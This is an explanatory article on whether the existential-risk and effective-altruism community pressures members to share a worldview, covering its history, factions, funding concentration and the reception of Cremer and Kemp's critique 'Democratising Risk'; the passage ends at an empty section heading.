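# Pressure to share a worldview in the existential-risk and techno-optimist community, and its effect on critics

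## The community, its factions and its shared assumptions

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could kill everyone or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Much of it now concerns artificial intelligence (AI). The people who do, fund and write about this research form a loose community, which grew out of the same circles as some of the technologists who want AI built as fast as possible.

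Critics say that this community expects its members to share a worldview, and that researchers who don't share it lose funding, jobs or acceptance. Defenders reply that members agree because arguments convinced them or because like-minded people joined, and that few communities seek criticism as actively. Judging between these accounts requires knowing who the members are, what they believe, and the different ways a group can come to agree.

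### From a mailing list to the AI companies

Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They were transhumanists, meaning they thought people should use technology to live longer, think better and eventually become something more than human. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) rates the institute's email list as perhaps more important than its conferences, since many people first came across transhumanism there in the mid-1990s. The early tone was libertarian, and a transhumanist author complained in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that much of the movement's politics came from "elitist, male, American libertarianism".

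Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, was another regular on the list. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its original purpose was to build a safe superintelligence, a machine far smarter than any person, because of the enormous good it could do. The institute later made the dangers its main focus, though Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, could not establish exactly when.

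Bostrom took a more academic route. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to get away from the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier gatherings. Complaints about closed-mindedness are therefore almost as old as the movement. In 2005 Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024.

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the modern rationalist community to 2006–2009, when the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong started and Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to reason well. Yudkowsky's institute also ran an annual conference and received donations from the investor Peter Thiel. According to the database LittleSis, Demis Hassabis met Thiel at that conference and secured his backing for a new AI company, DeepMind. Thiel invested in 2010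 and Google bought DeepMind in 2014, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of a book about Hassabis.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good, had different origins. Its early members cared mainly about global poverty, and their ties with the AI-risk circle strengthened only around 2013, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) therefore oversimplifies a little when it traces rationalism, effective altruism and the AI-risk debate to one 1990s mailing list. That account fits the rationalists much better than it fits the charity evaluators.

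Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought worry about the dangers of AI to a wide audience, and money and researchers followed. In 2015, a meeting brought AI builders such as Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever together with Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Elon Musk. A speaker on the podcast episode *The Scouts* recalls that the two groups had mostly not talked before then, and that each thought the other crazy or reckless. Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI soon afterwards, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021.

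### The ideas, and where techno-optimists part from them

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave the field its central definition. An existential risk threatens either to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Under the second half of this definition, a stable world government that halted technological progress forever would count as an existential disaster even if nobody died, because humanity would never reach a "posthuman" stage. Bostrom put the chance of some existential disaster at 25% or more.

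Two moral views usually accompany this definition. Total utilitarianism is the theory that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being across everyone who will ever live, so adding happy people makes the world better. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, and *strong* longtermism is the view that it is the overriding priority in many decisions.

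Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* shows how these views combine. It argues that a total utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed whenever the two conflict. If technology will one day let vast numbers of people live good lives across many galaxies, each year of delay loses some of those lives. But galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long and its years are about equally valuable, then raising the probability that humanity reaches it by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding ten million years of delay, which is far longer than any delay people could realistically cause.

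A techno-optimist, someone who holds that faster technological progress is the main source of human good and should not be slowed, can accept nearly all of this. The hopes are the same: cured diseases, abundance, minds and lives larger than ours. The quarrel is over two estimates, namely how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and whether slowing down would make one less likely. Put either number close to zero and the sum comes out in favour of speed. (Plenty of techno-optimists never do this sum, and argue from economic growth or from competition with China.)

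In 2002 Bostrom argued both for speeding up technology and for slowing some of it down. He wrote that "getting superintelligence early is desirable", since it would help against other dangers, and in the same passage he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Few people now hold both positions so comfortably. Thiel, once a donor to Yudkowsky, said in a September 2025 lecture that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky, according to recordings quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

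A person can also hold some of these beliefs without the others. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within twenty years can want to prevent it without having any view about distant galaxies. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile survey, Grba (2025) nonetheless treats transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism as one mutually reinforcing complex, following the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who named it the techno-utopian approach. Surveys of members would be needed to show how many hold all of these beliefs.

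### Factions, money and meeting places in late 2026

In September 2026 a guide for the general public, Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, sorted the participants into roughly these camps:

| Faction | What its members think and want | Prominent people |
|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationists and the tech right | AI will bring great benefits and needs little regulation; the tech right adds US dominance | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks |
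| Populist right | AI companies threaten jobs, children and traditional values; government should rein them in | Steve Bannon, Tucker Carlson |
| Safetyists | AI could kill everyone; governments should regulate it | Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo |
| Effective altruists | AI is one of several threats to humanity's long-term welfare; donors should fund work against it | Holden Karnofsky, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
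| AI ethics | Bias, surveillance and exploited labour are harms happening now and deserve the attention | Timnit Gebru |
| "AI as a normal technology" | AI is powerful but will bring neither utopia nor doom | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |

The boundaries between the factions are blurry. Yudkowsky's institute is older than effective altruism, and many people don't fit the guide's rule of thumb that effective altruists fund the research and safetyists do it, because they do both. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a key figure in effective altruism's early days but now keeps his distance, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Members AFP met at a New York conference in October, when the Trump administration was already attacking the movement, rejected the idea that it is a monolith. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre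 for Effective Altruism, said that global health had for years received much more of the movement's money than AI.

Academic observers emphasise what the safety researchers have in common. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on the field's direction. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical paper, describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group bound by shared commitments and methods and by overlapping funders, which developed mostly outside universities. But *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that the field has widened to include governance and the study of whole systems in use, partly in response to complaints of ideological sameness.

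Most of the money comes from a few sources. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which is funded mainly by the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest whose figures are often best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and expects $1 billion in 2026. That forecast may be too high, because Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises other donors, directed about $60 million in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, about $35 million. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but the bulletin expects it to give $250 million in 2026. A recruiting post for Coefficient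 Giving, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, mentions donors hoping to give away tens of billions of dollars within several years, most of it waiting on a tiny number of advisers.

People in the community publish on LessWrong and the EA Forum as well as in journals, and meet at the EA Global conferences. A common way into a job is the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), a training fellowship that began as a student side project. Coefficient Giving first funded that project in 2019, with a grant of $250,000. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and admits 4–7% of applicants. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at the big AI companies and government institutes.

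### Four ways to reach 90%

If 90 of the 100 staff at a research institute said they expected AI to cause a catastrophe, an outsider would learn very little from that number alone, because at least four processes could have produced it.

Perhaps the evidence persuaded them. If so, staff would have arrived with mixed views, moved towards the majority over time, and moved most after events such as a jump in what AI systems could do. Outsiders with no ties to the institute should shift the same way when they see the same evidence, and contrary evidence should bring the number down again. Individual stories of this kind are easy to find. Coefficient Giving's chief executive writes that he began as a sceptic about the importance of AI risk and expected progress to slow each year, but gave up that expectation as the measurements kept rising. The geneticist Nadav Brandes told AFP that he had found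 the movement's turn to AI off-putting and had been "totally wrong about it". Both men attribute their change of mind to events or arguments, which gives this explanation some support, but we can't tell from their stories how many others heard the same case, stayed unconvinced and drifted away.

Selection can produce a 90% majority at an institute without anyone changing their mind. If half of all potential recruits expect a catastrophe, believers have to be nine times as likely as sceptics to join. If one in ten expects it, they have to be 81 times as likely. Even that ratio may be plausible, since people who don't expect an AI catastrophe have little reason to apply for a job preventing one. Asking people for their views before they join would test this. If 90% of new staff already hold the view on their first day, nothing that happens inside the institute can explain their agreement.

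Deference means accepting a trusted person's conclusion without working through the argument. Everybody does this with doctors, and it is often sensible, but it weakens the evidence that the 90 provide. If 85 of them rely on the other five, an outsider has five judgements to go on. One can detect deference by asking each member for their reasoning and whose judgement they rely on, and by checking whether everyone's estimate moves when a trusted figure announces a new one without new evidence. There is some reason to expect deference here, since *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues that noted the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Members can also be quite open about it, seemingly without fear of the consequences. Under *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a history of the field posted on LessWrong, readers mocked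 the reverent treatment of Yudkowsky, and one joked that the summary had cut their own "hero worship" by 20% to 40%.

Conformity pressure, the cause critics usually have in mind, occurs when people expect rewards for agreeing or penalties for disagreeing, and this changes what they say or believe regardless of the evidence. The simplest test compares signed answers with anonymous ones. If 90 of an institute's staff say they expect catastrophe when their names are attached and 60 do anonymously, about 30 are hiding their real view. A gap of zero would not rule out pressure, since people under pressure for long enough may come to believe what they say. So one also has to look at consequences, for example whether equally good papers with different conclusions win grants at the same rate, and check whether people whose income does not depend on the community answer differently.

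None of these tests can show whether the 90 are right about AI, because a bad argument can persuade people and a frightened dissenter can be mistaken.

In practice the causes mix, and departures are the hardest to untangle. If an institute starts with 50 believers and 50 sceptics and 44 of the sceptics leave, believers make up 50 of the remaining 56, or 89%, although nobody has changed their mind or hidden a view. The sceptics may have left because other work interested them more, which is selection without pressure, or because colleagues stopped inviting them or funders stopped replying, which is selection caused by pressure. A survey of the remaining 56, even an anonymous one, would give the same result in both cases, so an investigator would have to trace the 44 and ask them why they left.

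## Cremer and Kemp's critique and how it was received

Carla Zoe Cremer is one of the people who left, and she has explained why at length. She grew up on a farm near Marburg in Germany, heard about effective altruism from a friend at Oxford and pledged a tenth of her income to charity. In 2017 the magazine *Stern* ran an article about her, and she became a public face of the movement in Germany. She later worked on AI and existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute. In *The good delusion*, an article about disillusioned members, Kinstler (2022) writes that Cremer eventually stopped calling herself an effective altruist, but Cremer says she never accepted the label.

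In 2019 Cremer began to worry that secrecy and deference to senior people were leading the effective altruism movement into groupthink. Many of her friends in the movement agreed, but most would not say so publicly. In July 2020 she made the argument in an essay on the EA Forum, which became one of the site's most-read posts of the year.

### The essay against value-alignment

People in the movement often say they want colleagues, donors and recruits who are "value-aligned". Cremer found the phrase repeatedly in documents published by the movement's organisations, but never found a definition. Sometimes it seemed to mean supporting effective altruism, sometimes sharing a general worldview, and sometimes working on the problems the movement ranked highest. She settled on a looser meaning, in which a person counts as aligned after picking up enough of the group's assumptions, methods, priorities,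 diet, donation habits and in-jokes, though nobody has said how much is enough.

Members value critical thinking, so a critic can be aligned too. Cremer says they enjoy disagreeing about peripheral questions, such as which of two charities does more good. Someone who doubts that the whole method of comparison works is more likely to seem not to have understood it.

Cremer understood why people prefer colleagues who agree with them, since a team that constantly had to debate the scientific method would get very little done. But effective altruists say they are uncertain about what is good, so they need colleagues who will notice when they go wrong. Cremer thought the preference for agreement was slowly removing those colleagues.

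Cremer started with how similar members already were. In the movement's 2019 survey, 81% favoured consequentialism, the view that outcomes decide whether an act is right, compared with about 23% of professional philosophers in a separate survey. Only 3% favoured deontology, which puts duties first, compared with 25% of the philosophers. Cremer allowed that the members might be right. But selection surely explains much of the similarity, since a movement devoted to producing the best outcomes will attract people who think outcomes are what matter.

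Hierarchy makes the community's views more alike over time. A handful of organisations control most of the grants, jobs and career advice, and their staff move between them, sometimes from receiving money to giving it out. If each organisation prefers people who agree with it, the next set of leaders will agree with each other a little more than the last.

Cremer attributes the overconfidence to the way members admire intelligence. When a junior member can't follow a leader's argument, either the argument is bad or the junior member is slow. Asking about it risks revealing that they are slow, so they keep quiet, and everyone else takes the silence for agreement. Cremer's impression was that members trusted their leaders most, then each other, then outside academics. Members therefore took a wild forecast from a respected insider seriously, but could dismiss an outside expert who objected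 as less rational.

Cremer acknowledged that she could prove little of this. She based the essay on her own experience from 2015 to 2020, and said hardly any data existed on how differently members think. People who read it before publication told her they recognised the picture, and that it was why some had left or never joined. A survey of remaining members would miss such accounts, though Cremer's acquaintances are not a random sample of those who left. One sympathetic reader thought her examples of hero worship were ordinary politeness towards someone answering questions online.

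Cremer's requests were modest. She wanted the movement to define value-alignment and measure how much of it was useful, and its members to treat the question of what is good as still open.

### Three beliefs that fit together

Cremer wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021) with Luke Kemp, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The paper moved from the movement's habits to the ideas behind the research it pays for. They argued that the study of existential risk had grown out of one worldview, the techno-utopian approach, and still depended on it.

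The approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Together they make the total well-being of possible future people, some of them digital, the basis for what we should do today. The estimates that Cremer and Kemp collected range from 10¹⁶ future people if humanity never leaves Earth to 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives if it spreads through space. With that much at stake, almost any measure that protects the future can look justified.

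Cremer and Kemp called the approach an "ideal type", a simplified model that real authors match to different degrees, much as real countries match the idea of capitalism. Using ideal types is normal in social science, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because an author who rejects one of the three beliefs can still count as an example.

### How a definition can take sides

In 2013 Bostrom published a more detailed version of his definition of existential risk. He described four failures, all measured against "technological maturity", which he defined as the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity can die out before reaching it, get permanently stuck short of it, reach it in a badly flawed form, or reach it and then go to ruin.

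If people lived sustainably for a billion years, treated each other as equals and never invented much, this definition, like the 2002 version, would count that as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp thought most people would find this strange, and some might think such a future had gone rather well. So a researcher who adopts the definition takes a side in a moral argument before estimating any probabilities.

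Two outcomes can belong to the same category without being equally bad, and Cremer and Kemp blur this difference when they write as if the definition made them morally equivalent. But the category also affects where money goes. Bostrom warned against spending scarce resources on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity but left technology able to recover could get lower priority than a stagnation that killed nobody.

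The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to avoid the problem in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential, and left open what that potential is. He argued that humanity should first make itself safe and then work out what it wants, in a period he called the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp considered this circular, because people can't know whether they have protected their potential until they have decided what it is. They conceded that almost nobody wants some futures, such as nuclear winter. That concession is enough to justify Ord's plan for preventing extinction, but it gives much less support to his claim that a permanent return to life without agriculture would be a catastrophe. Someone who cares more about equality than industry might dispute that claim. Cremer and Kemp saw an advantage in Bostrom's version, since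 readers can at least see its values and reject them.

### How dominant, and how unusual?

Cremer and Kemp counted citations on Google Scholar in May 2021 to show that the approach dominates the field. Two of Bostrom's papers, from 2002 and 2013, had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues that offered a different way of thinking about these risks had 24.

That is a ratio of about 44 to 1, but Bostrom's papers had been out much longer. Each of his papers received roughly 39 citations a year and the alternative roughly 8, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Some of the citations will also have come from critics. Cremer and Kemp themselves called the comparison imperfect. Their better evidence is that the field's best-known books, including *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, share much of the same vision, and that Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy,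 echoed it in his essays.

The evidence that most people don't share the vision is weaker. In the survey Cremer and Kemp used, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, and only a fraction of those can be total utilitarians, but philosophers are not the public. They also cited a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of them men, with a median age of 30 to 33. That survey shows who joined a transhumanist organisation, but very little about how many other people would agree with some of its ideas. When studies asked ordinary people about adding happy lives to the world, or about extinction, the answers depended on context and wording. This evidence supports little more than Cremer and Kemp's own description of the vision as "likely a rare view".

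Cremer and Kemp accepted that an unpopular view can still be correct, but they argued that when philosophers disagree so much about morality, it is dangerous to let a small and unusual group choose which risks everyone else will take.

### From the worldview to policy

Cremer and Kemp thought the approach led to bad policy as well as odd definitions. If the future might hold 10⁵⁴ people, then cutting the risk of losing it by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth more than saving a billion people now. A researcher who trusts this arithmetic can justify attention to almost any danger, however speculative. They thought this helped explain why the field worried more about AI, where people have to imagine how the disaster would happen, than about climate change, where there is far more data.

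Cremer and Kemp also accused the field of treating technological progress as unstoppable. They asked why so few researchers studied how to stop new technology if most of the danger comes from it. Ord recommended research into safe AI rather than a moratorium. Bostrom proposed developing technologies in a safer order, but they doubted that governments could manage this more easily than a simple ban. The charge is less fair now than it was in 2021, because many people who worry about AI now want governments to restrain it. The reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* allows for such restraint.

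Cremer and Kemp worried most about emergency powers. Governments have often used fear to escape normal limits, and the fear of extinction would be a stronger excuse than most. In the United States, the threat of nuclear war left the president with sole power to order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also pointed to a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considered how civilisation could survive a technology that let individuals destroy it. His answer included constant worldwide surveillance, with citizens wearing cameras and microphones called "freedom tags".

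Bostrom's argument is conditional, and one can read it as a thought experiment. Cremer and Kemp replied that he published it in a policy journal, with policy recommendations, and promoted it in a TED talk. But a worldwide ban on a dangerous technology also requires checking that nobody is building it, and they said little about how to do that without intrusive monitoring.

### What they wanted instead

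Their first proposal was to split the field in two. Some researchers would study what could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction, which is largely a scientific question. Others would debate how bad extinction would be and which futures are worth wanting. People who disagree completely about those ethical questions could still work together on the scientific one.

On the science, Cremer and Kemp recommended borrowing from climate science and disaster research. Researchers in those fields study the hazard itself, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are, and whether the response makes things worse. For example, a moderate volcanic eruption can be more dangerous than its size suggests if it hits infrastructure that the rest of the world depends on.

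Cremer and Kemp proposed that the public decide which risks to accept, through surveys and citizens' assemblies. They argued that the future belongs to everyone. They also cited the theorists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who hold that diverse groups can solve problems better than more uniform groups of individually stronger thinkers. Finally, they argued that ordinary voters would never agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia.

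The last reason is persuasive, but the first is weaker than it looks. Although a citizens' assembly would represent people alive today much better than a few philosophers do, a longtermist could fairly object that it would still leave out future people, who have the most at stake in the very long run and are nearly everyone the argument is about.

### Twenty-eight revisions

In December 2020 Kemp showed Cremer an early draft of the paper that he had written with Émile Torres, a former member of the community who had become one of its harshest critics. Cremer later wrote on the EA Forum, as CarlaZoeC, that she had found the arguments promising but wanted to change the tone and content. Torres wanted to warn outsiders about longtermism, while Cremer wanted to start a discussion among insiders. Torres had also published large parts of the draft separately. The three agreed to part ways, and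 Cremer admitted that one consideration was how badly effective altruists would react to Torres's name.

Kinstler reports that the paper then went through 28 revisions and had more than 20 readers. Some told the authors that they and their institutions might lose funding, and advised them not to publish. In Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer recalled people saying that the two institutes might vanish. Others objected to the word "elitist", or complained that the paper wasn't "loving enough". When the authors announced the paper on the EA Forum, they said they had lost collaborators over the dispute.

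After publication, about a dozen effective altruists thanked Cremer privately. One of them wrote, "I was too cowardly to post on the issue publicly", for fear of being "canceled". Another person told her that after criticising the system they had been judged a troublemaker who should not get funding. This person claimed to have actually been penalised, but they are anonymous and Cremer gave no details that anyone could check.

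Cremer and Kemp took the number of drafts as evidence that readers were holding even simple claims, such as the benefits of democratic debate, to an unusually high standard. But it could also suggest goodwill, since more than 20 busy people gave their time to a paper attacking their field, and Cremer and Kemp thank them in the acknowledgements for making it much stronger. Torres's early involvement doesn't seem to explain the hostility, since Cremer says the people who gave the warnings knew nothing about it.

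The warnings about money are harder to explain as careful reviewing. Still, a colleague who says "you might lose your funding" is reporting a belief about funders, and may be trying to help. Nobody has identified a funder who made such a threat. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fear was warranted.

### The funders reply

Several people with influence over grants replied under the announcement. They included William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, and Nick Beckstead, who in 2022 was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. People from Open Philanthropy and from EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of the movement's donors, also replied. The general message was that criticism of this kind would not count against applicants. Cremer, posting as CarlaZoeC, thanked Beckstead for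 a statement she called "helpful for anyone who might worry about funding".

A public promise like this has some value because critics can quote it if a funder breaks it. It can't settle whether the earlier fear was reasonable, because most grant decisions are private and rejected applicants rarely learn the real reason. It also doesn't bind the colleagues, supervisors and reviewers who gave the original warnings.

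In the months after publication, Cremer wrote that effective altruists had "so far been kind" to her and seemed to care that every argument was heard. Some had also suggested that she was promoting her work under false names, which she denied. She noticed that insiders still found the paper too harsh, while outsiders found it too timid.

Some members said readers had resisted the paper simply because it was weakly argued. Parts of it were weak. The citation count exaggerates, the surveys don't measure what most people want, and the case for bans doesn't address enforcement. These weaknesses would explain long comments, requests for changes and even some irritation, but not why anyone brought up donations, unless people worried that a poor paper would embarrass the institutes. In that case, concern about reputation was already affecting what people felt able to publish.

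Members argued about the case for years. One defender called the movement unusually open to criticism and treated Cremer and Kemp's experience as a disputed exception. Opponents replied that there would be few examples if people were afraid to publish. This is logically sound, but opponents could say the same thing even if they were wrong, so counting famous cases can't settle the disagreement.

### What the authors did next

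MacAskill offered to talk, and in February 2022 Cremer spent an hour in his office going through a list of possible reforms. By her account, she then emailed him about how to test shared control over grants and offered to advise whoever ran the project. MacAskill said he was busy and would pass it to his team, and she never heard back. Cremer also had the impression that he thought the existing way of raising and distributing money was rigorous enough. MacAskill disputed this to Kinstler and said he favoured more diversity among donors.

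If Cremer's account is right, the movement's leaders listened politely and then did very little, which is a different failing from punishing a critic. They set up a contest for criticism, but she had hoped for changes in who makes decisions. She told Kinstler that MacAskill had been "a bit of my last hope".

After Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed in November 2022, people began to treat Cremer as a prophet. She declined most of the credit, writing as CarlaZoeC that her reforms had been good ideas before FTX and that its failure didn't prove them right. She also thought it would be ridiculous to blame MacAskill alone. Kemp said he was relieved that the collapse had come before it could do more damage, and hoped it would force the movement to reform. When Griffes (2023) shared Cremer's Vox article on the EA Forum, one member found "some very legitimate concerns" in it alongside "a few potshots".

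The paper does not seem to have ended either author's career. In January 2023 Cremer was a doctoral student in psychology at Oxford, funded by the Future of Humanity Institute, whose founder's definitions she had criticized. This funding is weaker evidence of its tolerance if the institute committed the money before the paper came out. The institute closed in 2024, but no evidence connects the closure to the paper.

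Some researchers in the field came to accept one of Cremer and Kemp's main complaints. In May 2023 the pair's institutes held a workshop on pluralism, where participants signed a *Statement on pluralism in existential risk studies*. They admitted that the field had "not yet achieved this necessary pluralism" and committed themselves to bringing it about. *Democratising Risk* was published in September 2024 as a 50-page chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024). Kemp has since turned to the history of societal collapse. In his 2025 book on the subject, *Goliath's Curse*, he pursues the paper's concern with concentrated power across thousands of years.

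## How funding, status and language could filter criticism

In January 2023, about ten effective altruists posted *Doing EA Better*, an unsigned essay of more than 20,000 words, on the EA Forum. They had written most of it before FTX collapsed two months earlier. Most of them worked on existential risk, and most lived on short-term grants or on savings while they applied for more. The essay adopts much of Cremer's critique, but it also tries to explain how a movement could discourage criticism even if its leaders sincerely wanted it.

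The authors wrote that members of the movement train themselves to notice their own biases but pay little attention to how the group reasons. They cited research suggesting that groups think better when members have varied backgrounds, feel free to speak and don't defer to a leader. The researcher John Halstead replied that this research is politically charged and its findings are mixed. He cited a paper that found a group's performance depends mainly on its members' intelligence.

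The authors also used a test from the philosopher Helen Longino, who thought a scientific community needs recognised places for criticism, shared standards, a habit of responding to critics, and equal intellectual authority among its members. They thought the movement did much better on the first two than on the others. A forum full of objections is a recognised place for criticism, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone who controls a budget will respond.

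### Deep and shallow critique

The essay calls a critique shallow if it accepts the movement's basic method and adjusts a result. Its example is a claim that some programme deserves a rating 12% higher than its current one. A deep critique suggests that something fundamental is wrong, and the essay contains several. One is that existential-risk researchers list hazards such as AI and engineered pandemics, estimate the probability of each and mostly work on them one at a time. The essay favours the methods of disaster researchers, as Cremer and Kemp did, and says those researchers abandoned this approach decades ago. If this criticism is right, the field would have to rethink a large share of its research and grants.

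The authors thought the movement loved shallow critiques and resisted deep ones. But this distinction is hard to use, because they also listed other signs of depth, such as attacking a prominent person, writing like an outsider or having unfamiliar politics. Another difficulty, raised by a reader quoted in *EAs should read more deep critiques of EA, especially external ones*, is that every critic will think their own critique is deep. If members reject an angry anticapitalist essay that disputes how they rank causes, they may dislike its conclusion, its tone or its politics, or they may have found a mistake in it. Separating these explanations would require showing members the same argument in insider and outsider language and comparing their reactions.

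Criticism could be filtered without anyone censoring it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 researchers have a deep objection and 100 have a shallow one. An objection has an effect only if its author dares to write it, finds the time, attracts readers and is taken seriously. If 70% of deep objections pass each of these four steps, 24 get through. If 95% of shallow ones do, 81 get through. Leaders would then see plenty of criticism, more than three-quarters of it shallow, and might honestly conclude that their critics had few fundamental complaints. Nobody has measured the real percentages, so the argument depends on the evidence for each step.

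### Money from a few connected sources

A researcher who depends on one funder can keep quiet even if nobody threatens them. Work on existential risk is hard to fund outside the movement, and grantmakers know each other, so a researcher may fear that if one of them sees an unpopular view in an application, the rest will hear about it. Funders have promised not to punish critics, but a researcher can test that promise only by risking next year's income. *Doing EA Better* describes silence as the rational choice for most people in this position, even if the funders are sincere.

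They relied mostly on their own observations. They reported that few deep critiques seemed to win grants and that grantmakers had similar backgrounds and opinions. They also reported repeatedly hearing grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the people doing it weren't value-aligned enough. This last report would be strong evidence if they had named the grantmakers or the work. The scarcity of funded critiques is weaker evidence, since it could also mean that few critics applied or that their proposals were poor.

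The concentration of funding is easier to document. The funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025, of which Coefficient Giving gave $400 million, or about 72%. The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, with Coefficient Giving's contribution rising to $1 billion but its share falling to 56%. If it gave $400 million again, its share would be about a third. All of these figures are rough because the bulletin counts some money twice, leaves out Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants, and bases its $350 million forecast for Longview Philanthropy on doubling the figure for the first half of the year.

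Coefficient Giving also finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications, so critics its staff never think to approach have no rejection to complain about.

Jack Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares this to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Lewars, who advises large donors, thinks that the number of funders matters less than whether anyone could replace the main one if it withdrew, and that for many organisations nobody could. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This is some of the most direct evidence that grantees anticipate the funder's views, although Lewars was describing decisions about strategy, and the question may be ordinary prudence. He admits that his business gives him an interest in the argument.

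Lewars takes seriously one drawback of having more funders. If each can act alone, a harmful project needs only one enthusiastic backer, even if all the others would refuse it. Some of what critics see as gatekeeping could therefore be caution. Lewars proposes a handful of large funders who consult one another, though he concedes that they might all hire the same kind of people.

New money is coming from the AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, or about $21 billion on the estimates it quoted. After the company's stock-market debut in November, KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put their commitment at $112 billion. Anthropic also plans to place 5% of its shares in a charitable fund. OpenAI let staff donate shares in 2021 and 2022 and, after an 18-month delay, again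 in November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).

Very little of the new Anthropic money has reached anyone yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the founders can revoke their pledges. The share price also fell below the offer price within a week. Not all of the money will go to AI safety.

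The windfall will help critics only if the new donors make their own funding decisions. Coefficient Giving now runs funds for particular causes that outsiders can join, and it invites people who give more than $250,000 a year. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* calls this option tempting for a newly rich effective altruist with little free time. If fifty such donors join the same fund, one set of grantmakers still decides whether a critic gets money from it.

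### Friends, housemates and former colleagues

According to *Doing EA Better*, many of the movement's most powerful people are or were close friends, flatmates or romantic partners. A reviewer who criticises an organisation may therefore have to see its director socially. *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA* says longtermist organisations get so little public evaluation partly because the people qualified to do it are often social peers of those they would evaluate.

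Funders also hire from the institutes they fund. Luke Muehlhauser left his post as director of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, for Open Philanthropy in May 2015. Less than two years later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, and its grants to the institute had passed $14 million by 2023. About a tenth of Open Philanthropy's staff had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. *Doing EA Better* stressed that it wasn't accusing Muehlhauser or anyone else of malpractice. In a young field, the people who understand the work have usually worked in the same few places, and a grantmaker who knows an institute well may judge it better than a stranger would.

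The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to researchers, is a more troubling example. In August 2019 its own disclosures showed that several grants had gone to housemates and personal friends of its grantmakers. The fund later indicated that it would tighten its rules, but it then reportedly seems to have stopped publishing such disclosures. This is evidence of possible favouritism, not of anyone punishing a critic, but the two are connected because a small fund that gives money to friends has less left for strangers.

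### Deference and votes

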